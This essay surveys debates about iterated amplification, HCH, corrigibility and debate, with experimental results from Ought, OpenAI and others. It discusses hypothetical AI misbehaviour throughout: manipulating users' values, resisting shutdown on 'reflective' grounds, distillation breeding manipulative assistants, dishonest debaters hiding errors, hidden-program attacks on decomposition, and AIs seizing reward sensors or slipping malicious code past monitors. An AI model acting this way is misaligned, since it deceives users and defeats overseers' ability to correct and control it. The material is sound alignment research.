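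Stuart Armstrong (2018) had raised a similar problem with persuasion in *The limits of corrigibility*. If an AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, he argued, "there's no such thing as corrigible behaviour", because the AI could get people to agree to anything without ever seeming to push them. Christiano accepted that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely. His reply started from how the user would answer if asked whether they wanted their AI to choose its actions in order to change their values. This test helps against deliberate persuasion, but it helps less when the user's values shift as an unintended side effect.

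Dai suggested a hybrid approach in which the AI's ultimate goal would refer to the values that a group of idealized humans would settle on after long reflection. These humans could be, for example, detailed computer emulations of people living together in a safe and familiar virtual world, out of reach of manipulation. Nobody has the computing power to run such a world, so the AI would start by learning from real people. If they later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealized humans would want. Ordinary iterated amplification has no such standard outside the user.

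Christiano replied that people have two roles in his scheme, as overseers and as users. Overseers train the AI to reason helpfully, and developers can select them, train them and arrange their work to limit the damage from their flaws. Users are the people the AI is meant to help, and trained supervisors can't take their place. To protect users, he suggested research on what corrupts values, AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and policies such as careful default settings for technologies that might manipulate people. He accepted that a lot of damage could happen before AIs were good enough to take over this research. He pictured the overseer as an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to google.com. Dai pointed out that Google would be unlikely to let a visitor modify its AI or shut it down, so "corrigible" in this setting would mean something more like "helpful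 within company policy".

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) lists five ways AI might still lead to a good future if that requires answering hard philosophical questions. People could answer the questions first and program in the answers. They could solve metaphilosophy and program that in. An AI could learn to do philosophy from humans or simulations of them, as in the hybrid approach. Humanity could halt technological progress before colonizing space and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or corrigible AIs, as in Christiano's scheme, could protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have worked out the answers. Dai thought each route was likely to go wrong.

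Christiano didn't join the discussion that followed, but Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, defended the last route. Shah expected that overseers who worried about their values drifting would tell their AIs, and that the AIs would then take care. He saw deliberate corruption of values mainly as an incentive problem for policy to deal with. Dai replied that competition would push companies to build AIs that obey customers, who may not be so careful. He added that even a cautious AI might be stuck, because the questions it needs to ask people could corrupt their values.

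Shah then asked why the overseer and the AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that arrives before people have made much progress may not help much. This assumes that AI will be as weak at philosophy as people are. Shah suspected the opposite, since humans are only "just barely" capable of philosophy and machines might have more room to improve on them. In the thread under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai added that companies will spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability because customers will pay for it, which is a reason for pessimism however hard philosophy is. He also admitted to William Saunders that there was a significant chance philosophy would turn out to be easy enough for a fairly good future, but he didn't want to rely on that luck.

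### Short-term preferences and the long run

Dai's worry about competition came up again in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers a world where humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. They don't need to know yet what they want, as long as the influence is flexible enough to use later. This argument works only if, for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has one that gains about as much flexible influence. Christiano called this assumption a good enough approximation to act on and listed eleven ways it could fail. One, which he credited to Dai, is that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. For example, if people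 find "maximize the complexity of the universe" more convincing than anything subtler, those who want complexity can use persuasion in a way that their rivals can't copy.

Dai thought the approach had a deeper problem, which was that a corrigible AI would be at a disadvantage against an AI that plans centuries ahead for its own goal. As he understood Christiano, a corrigible AI follows the user's short-term preferences, mistakes included. Christiano explained that by a short-term preference he meant something like making money while keeping the user in control of it, or gaining influence that the user can use later, rather than "start a car company". Dai quoted earlier posts in which the AI only schedules an appointment or fixes a bug. Christiano seemed to him to mean narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

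Christiano said that the narrow versions were methods for one step of training and that the finished AI would be much more capable. He also clarified that corrigibility, for him, concerns "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what users would prefer if they understood the situation better. His post *Corrigibility* had listed helping the user "remain in effective control" of resources, and a user who doesn't know which resources matter can't judge this unaided. Issa Rice, trying to follow the exchange, counted six senses in which a preference could be short-term or long-term. Christiano said he meant only that the preference is about the near future and about what to do next. The user may still rank near-term outcomes by their distant consequences.

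This clarification answers much of the charge of equivocation, but it makes the AI's judgment more important. If the AI concludes that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it is unclear whether it may resist when the user tries to switch it off. Dai noted that corrigibility in MIRI's original sense forbids such resistance. Christiano said developers might want to enforce corrigibility even where reflection would favor something else, to make the system more robust. Dai added that the AI would also have to learn correctly how its user reflects. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the scheme would most likely fail by not achieving this.

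Dai and Christiano didn't resolve the question of competition. Christiano argued that if users expect other agents' resources to prove more useful, their own AI will serve them better by doing what those agents do. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might know that his opponent was getting better positions but be unable to do anything about it unless he handed every move to an AI that plays directly to win. Christiano's preferences-on-reflection seem to allow that, provided the AI can give the user what it wins in a form the user can control. But he never described in detail how it would do this. He said that communication had become too hard and that he wouldn't have much time for the discussion soon.

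### Philosophy and questions that are hard to check

In 2023 Dai asked Christiano the more basic question of why HCH is a good thing for an AI to approximate if human reasoning is so unreliable. He had looked for recent arguments in its favor and found few. His example of unreliable reasoning was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the second one. Most professional decision theorists apparently take both boxes, which Dai regards as a mistake. Someone who agrees with them will find the example less convincing, though continued disagreement over such a simple case doesn't suggest that the field reasons reliably. Dai also thought the burden of proof should fall on AI labs, not their critics. Christiano seems not to have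 answered. By then he was relying less on HCH than on claims about how teams of weak agents fare against strong ones.

Dai has since focused more on what AI companies and governments should do. He has argued for pausing AI development soon, partly to gain time to work on metaphilosophy or make AIs better at philosophy. He has also urged philosophers to explain these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, since trying to solve them directly may not be the best use of their time. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), he discussed whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

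Dai also raises a new problem for corrigibility in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. He suggests that an AI with better philosophical and strategic judgment than people may find it hard to justify deferring to them. If so, his own remedy of making AIs better at philosophy could weaken the corrigibility that Christiano's scheme relies on. One commenter replied that this argument may wrongly treat AIs as natural agents, when developers shape what they want.

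The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AIs could well become good at it, while granting that the biggest obstacle is that nobody can verify most answers. Dai had worried about this in 2018. He compared kinds of intellectual progress to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts computational problems by difficulty. The lowest levels include problems whose solutions are easy to check, and several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up progress of that kind. If philosophy belongs higher up or outside the hierarchy, even a perfectly obedient AI could widen the gap between what people can do and what they understand.

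## Can many limited agents form one capable and aligned system?

Even if every overseer were safe and wise, iterated amplification would still need a group that is more capable than its members and just as well-meaning. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano could get both. In a 2018 critique that includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room gives fluent answers. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that the man then has no way to express his own taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant.

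Christiano described to Yudkowsky people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another's phone numbers, with nobody grasping the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that an agent's good intentions apply to what it understands, so if the group understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions can't guide what the group does with it.

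Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use. He asked how a series of agents who each start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening would invent this method, unless they were blindly operating a machine that ran a smarter AI. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

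Christiano proposed settling the question with experiments on simpler tasks. He argued elsewhere that anything people can formalize, including calculus, can be divided among many people who each work only briefly, because formal rules slowly reach the same results that intuition reaches quickly. One commenter doubted this would work for creative science, because a scientist might need a week to absorb all the earlier work, only to be replaced by another who needs a week to do the same. Christiano replied that the knowledge itself could be divided among many agents. The group can be very slow, since only the distilled model has to be fast, but he said it was an open question whether the division would work.

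Christiano never claimed that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He wrote that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", and he thought it came from specific optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever wins the members' approval, which may find ways to manipulate them. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. This plan answers the general Chinese room argument but not the particular case, because the group still has to invent things like Hessian-free optimization without a dangerous search.

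### Exact and inexact imitation

Yudkowsky was most interested in imitating humans exactly, because it would avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would give its programs only the properties that the person would.

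But perfect copies are hard to make. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a program that could beat Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, would be easier than building one that reproduced his style so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference. An AI that could copy a whole person exactly would therefore already be a superintelligence, and developers would have to control it before the scheme could begin.

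Whether Yudkowsky would trust a less exact copy depends on the kind of error. He would trust an AI that was just like Christiano except five IQ points duller, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, because that AI could have any flaw that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he relied instead on audits by a smarter overseer, which he called informed oversight, and on red teams or proofs to rule out disastrous behavior. Imperfect copies could then make many mistakes as long as they did no harmful optimization. If either defense turned out to be impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

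The two men had also discussed training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be faithful, and checking them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that removing the bad ones might take 14 million samples, each a day of someone's thought, or about 38,000 years of thinking. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons. He agreed that running a million predictors would be far too slow, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the scheme. In another discussion that spring, however, he said that a constant tenfold overhead would make him pessimistic but wouldn't be fatal in itself. He wanted the overhead to shrink as a share of the total as AI systems grow.

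Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again in the comments on Zhu's FAQ. Yudkowsky expected training to produce something close to the intended behavior but full of "weird squiggles", meaning ordinary-looking inputs that set off the wrong response. Christiano replied that he needed only a model that never fails beyond recovery, not a close match, and that training could leave a wide margin around such failures. He compared the work to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort at first but can then handle ever stronger attackers with larger keys. Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that alignment scales like this, and thought Yudkowsky gave it less than one in ten.

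Yudkowsky made a further objection there that doesn't depend on these odds. If people could inspect each small step of thought for properties that add up to an intelligent and corrigible whole, they would know enough to build such a system directly, without assembling it from limited agents. Christiano could answer, as he did to Dai, that amplification turns a slow method into a fast one, but someone would still have to find the slow method.

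### Does alignment carry over from round to round?

Stuart Armstrong thought that "preserving alignment" was badly defined, pointing out in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that most systems are aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages. Let Tₙ be the tasks that Aₙ attempts and Pₙ the policies it can choose from. If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, developers may well be able to ensure that Aₙ₊₁ is aligned under those same conditions. But they want to use Aₙ₊₁ on the larger tasks Tₙ₊₁ with the wider options Pₙ₊₁, and its earlier alignment doesn't guarantee that it will behave well there.

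Splitting up the work makes this worse, because an agent with a small task may not know enough to do it well. Armstrong imagined an AI driving a virtuous person to an important meeting when a pigeon gets in the way. The decision to swerve depends on whether the pigeon is one of thousands in the city or the last male of its species. Giving every agent the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, and writing down all the tradeoffs in advance would require solving the problem of human values first.

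He also described how manipulation could develop without anyone intending it. Suppose the human asks several copies of an assistant for a plan and stops them all as soon as one plan looks good. Distillation then favors assistants that quickly produce plans the human likes. After a few more rounds, these assistants may be experts at manipulating the human.

A commenter replied that the agents are supposed to pass on corrigibility, not a full set of values, and that small errors in corrigibility may do less harm than small errors in values, but warned that this advantage might not be real. Later in 2018 Christiano gave Armstrong a stricter definition, under which an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also judges its successors in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge their own successors. Armstrong accepted that this property carries over from round to round,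 but found it much less intuitive that a human could give it to the first agent.

Another commenter worried that errors would compound. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it survives 100 rounds is about 90%, and the chance that it survives 1,000 is about 37%. Smaller steps make each successor easier to check but require more rounds. The calculation assumes that alignment, once lost, never comes back. Christiano's reply to Armstrong therefore depends on his hope that somewhat corrigible agents would repair their own defects.

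Christiano was looking for objections like these. In *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Half went to Dai for his argument about learning corrigibility in small pieces, and $2,000 went to Saunders for explaining a constraint on the design. Eric Langlois won the other $3,000 for an objection to security amplification. He noted that Christiano's procedure for splitting questions lets the group as a whole run any computer program. An attacker might therefore hide a program in an input and get the group to run it, although no member ever sees anything dangerous.

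Hackers already do something similar to ordinary software with "return-oriented programming", in which they chain together fragments of a program's own code to make it do something new. Saunders added that such an attack may be harder for the group to notice if each agent sees very little. Langlois didn't show that anyone could find an input like this for a well-designed group. Christiano paid for the objection because it gave a reason to think security amplification is harder than it looks.

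### Two billion years of thought

The case for capability rests on universality, the idea that enough copies and time can make up for limited ability. Zhu defends it in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* by asking whether someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could ever prove Fermat's last theorem. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, since people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics. He then supposes that 100 years of thought at IQ 160 are worth one year at 180, and that the same rate holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. The person with an IQ of 120 would therefore need

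2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

Two billion years is about 730 billion days. If a model can do one day of work at the start and each round roughly doubles that amount, 40 rounds are enough, so the size of the number isn't the main problem.

The argument depends on the exchange rate between time and ability. Zhu chose 100 to 1, but any finite rate would give a finite answer. If there is a necessary idea that a person with an IQ of 140 would never have, however long they thought, no finite rate is enough. Christiano thinks that chimpanzees aren't universal, so there must be a threshold, and the argument assumes that people with an IQ of 120 are above it. Yudkowsky thought that someone with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years. But at Zhu's rate, a thousand years at IQ 100 equal only about five weeks at IQ 140, so both men could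 be right.

Zhu's argument is also about one person who remembers everything, whereas nobody in HCH thinks for long. Ajeya Cotra, who had written an early summary of Christiano's scheme, and Rohin Shah had both compared HCH to one person thinking for a long time. In 2021 a commenter asked where people had got the idea that the two give the same benefits, and described HCH as more like an infinite bureaucracy. One defender of the comparison gave the example of house-hunting, where a buyer with years to spare could study every neighborhood in hundreds of cities, while a buyer with many clones could assign each clone one feature of one neighborhood, have others combine the results, and compare the winners.

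The critic answered that this assumes the problem can be split up. The defenders agreed, and Shah said safety requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert. Another commenter traced the comparison to Christiano's original post on HCH.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that people rarely find good ways to split a problem that nobody has split before. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but amplification also needs the subproblems to divide, and a single one that doesn't can spoil the result. He cited the poor record of large organizations as evidence. Dai was also skeptical of HCH, but he didn't think this evidence applied to it, because economists attribute much of the waste in organizations to the conflicting interests of the people in them, and copies of one well-meaning person have no such conflicts.

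Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who had basically the same aims and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People can share aims without knowing what the others know. He also described how a tree of honest people could go wrong. Someone far down ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. People at each level pass on the messages they find most compelling, so what reaches the top may be very persuasive but wrong.

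Reinforcement learning might also find solutions that a group can't reach step by step. A commenter on the prize post asked how amplification could reproduce creative insight when people don't know how they get their ideas. Christiano and Saunders suggested solving small search problems first and training a model to estimate which partial solutions are promising, as AlphaGo Zero does. The commenter objected that the model might learn shortcuts that don't help with longer problems. Saunders agreed that some of what the model learned would be lost, but thought enough might carry over to keep the search improving.

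### Experiments with people and models

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first machine learning test of iterated amplification in 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They trained models on five algorithmic problems. One was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times. To find an item's position after 2k shuffles, the system finds its position after k, then finds where k more would move it. A simple program split the problems in place of a human. The models learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers to the full problems, and learned at most modestly slower than models trained on those answers. But the researchers already knew how to split each problem, so they didn't test whether a group of agents could discover how.

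Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018) introduced a project to study how tasks can be split, using human participants. In an experiment Ought published in 2020, participants judged arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument and could not see the review. Together they caught some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

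In 2021, OpenAI tried a more natural task, training versions of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book and then summarize the summaries until one remained. People could judge each stage without reading the whole book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human summaries, and about 15% of them 5 out of 7. Many of the model summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

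### Errors that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a deeper obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, in late 2020 while working on debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. The honest debater can tell from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one assertion is false but not which one. A judge who picks a range at random will probably pick one that contains no factor, and the honest debater can't point to a better one.

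The same thing can happen in amplification. A group may split a bad argument into steps that all look sound to the people checking them, and possibly neither the group nor the model it is training can locate the error. An honest argument with 1,000 sound steps would look much the same. Earlier objections were mostly about tasks that can't be split up, but this problem arises in a task that splits easily, because checking each step doesn't show whether the whole argument is right.

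Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to challenge, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. In the example of the large number, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of being empty. If the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, it can't show which estimate is wrong. But multiplying the 1,000 estimates gives only about a 37% chance that every range is empty, so the claim that the number is prime is no longer convincing.

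They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the honest argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of the smaller claims doesn't change the conclusion. The 1,000-range argument fails this condition even when the number is prime, since lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% overturns it. The method therefore protects against obfuscated arguments but may leave true claims unproved if they have no stable argument. Nobody knows how many important questions have a stable argument.

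Work with language models has made splitting up tasks more practical. By 2022, Ought was training models by supervising their reasoning processes instead of their results. A year later, in *Iterated Decomposition*, its researchers split up questions about scientific papers and refined whichever steps failed. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. Each agent handled a single move and voting removed mistakes, so the system finished without an error. This is strong evidence that a group can be far more reliable than its members. But the researchers gave the agents the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the agents could invent anything themselves, which is what Yudkowsky doubted.

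### What Christiano and Leike expected in 2023

By 2023 Christiano thought that neither debate nor iterated amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and he called obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. He was working on that progress himself, but he saw little sign that the problem would matter in practice for aligning modestly superhuman systems. He also thought that splitting up tasks had become a core part of the default approach at all the leading labs.

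Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI, had never seen a good reason to believe these methods would scale indefinitely. He wanted to use the methods to align models about as capable as humans, which could then do alignment research. Such models wouldn't have to compete in a market, so he could accept some loss of performance to supervise them more closely. He planned to combine this supervision with interpretability research, adversarial testing and work on how models generalize from easy tasks to hard ones.

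Leike was also willing to rely on AIs to evaluate one another's work, while Christiano preferred to have overseers judge proposed actions before anyone carried them out. Christiano feared that if AIs were rewarded for results, they might eventually seize control of the sensors or computers that measured those results. Leike thought the important question was whether a smart AI could slip malicious code past a motivated human with help from an equally smart AI.
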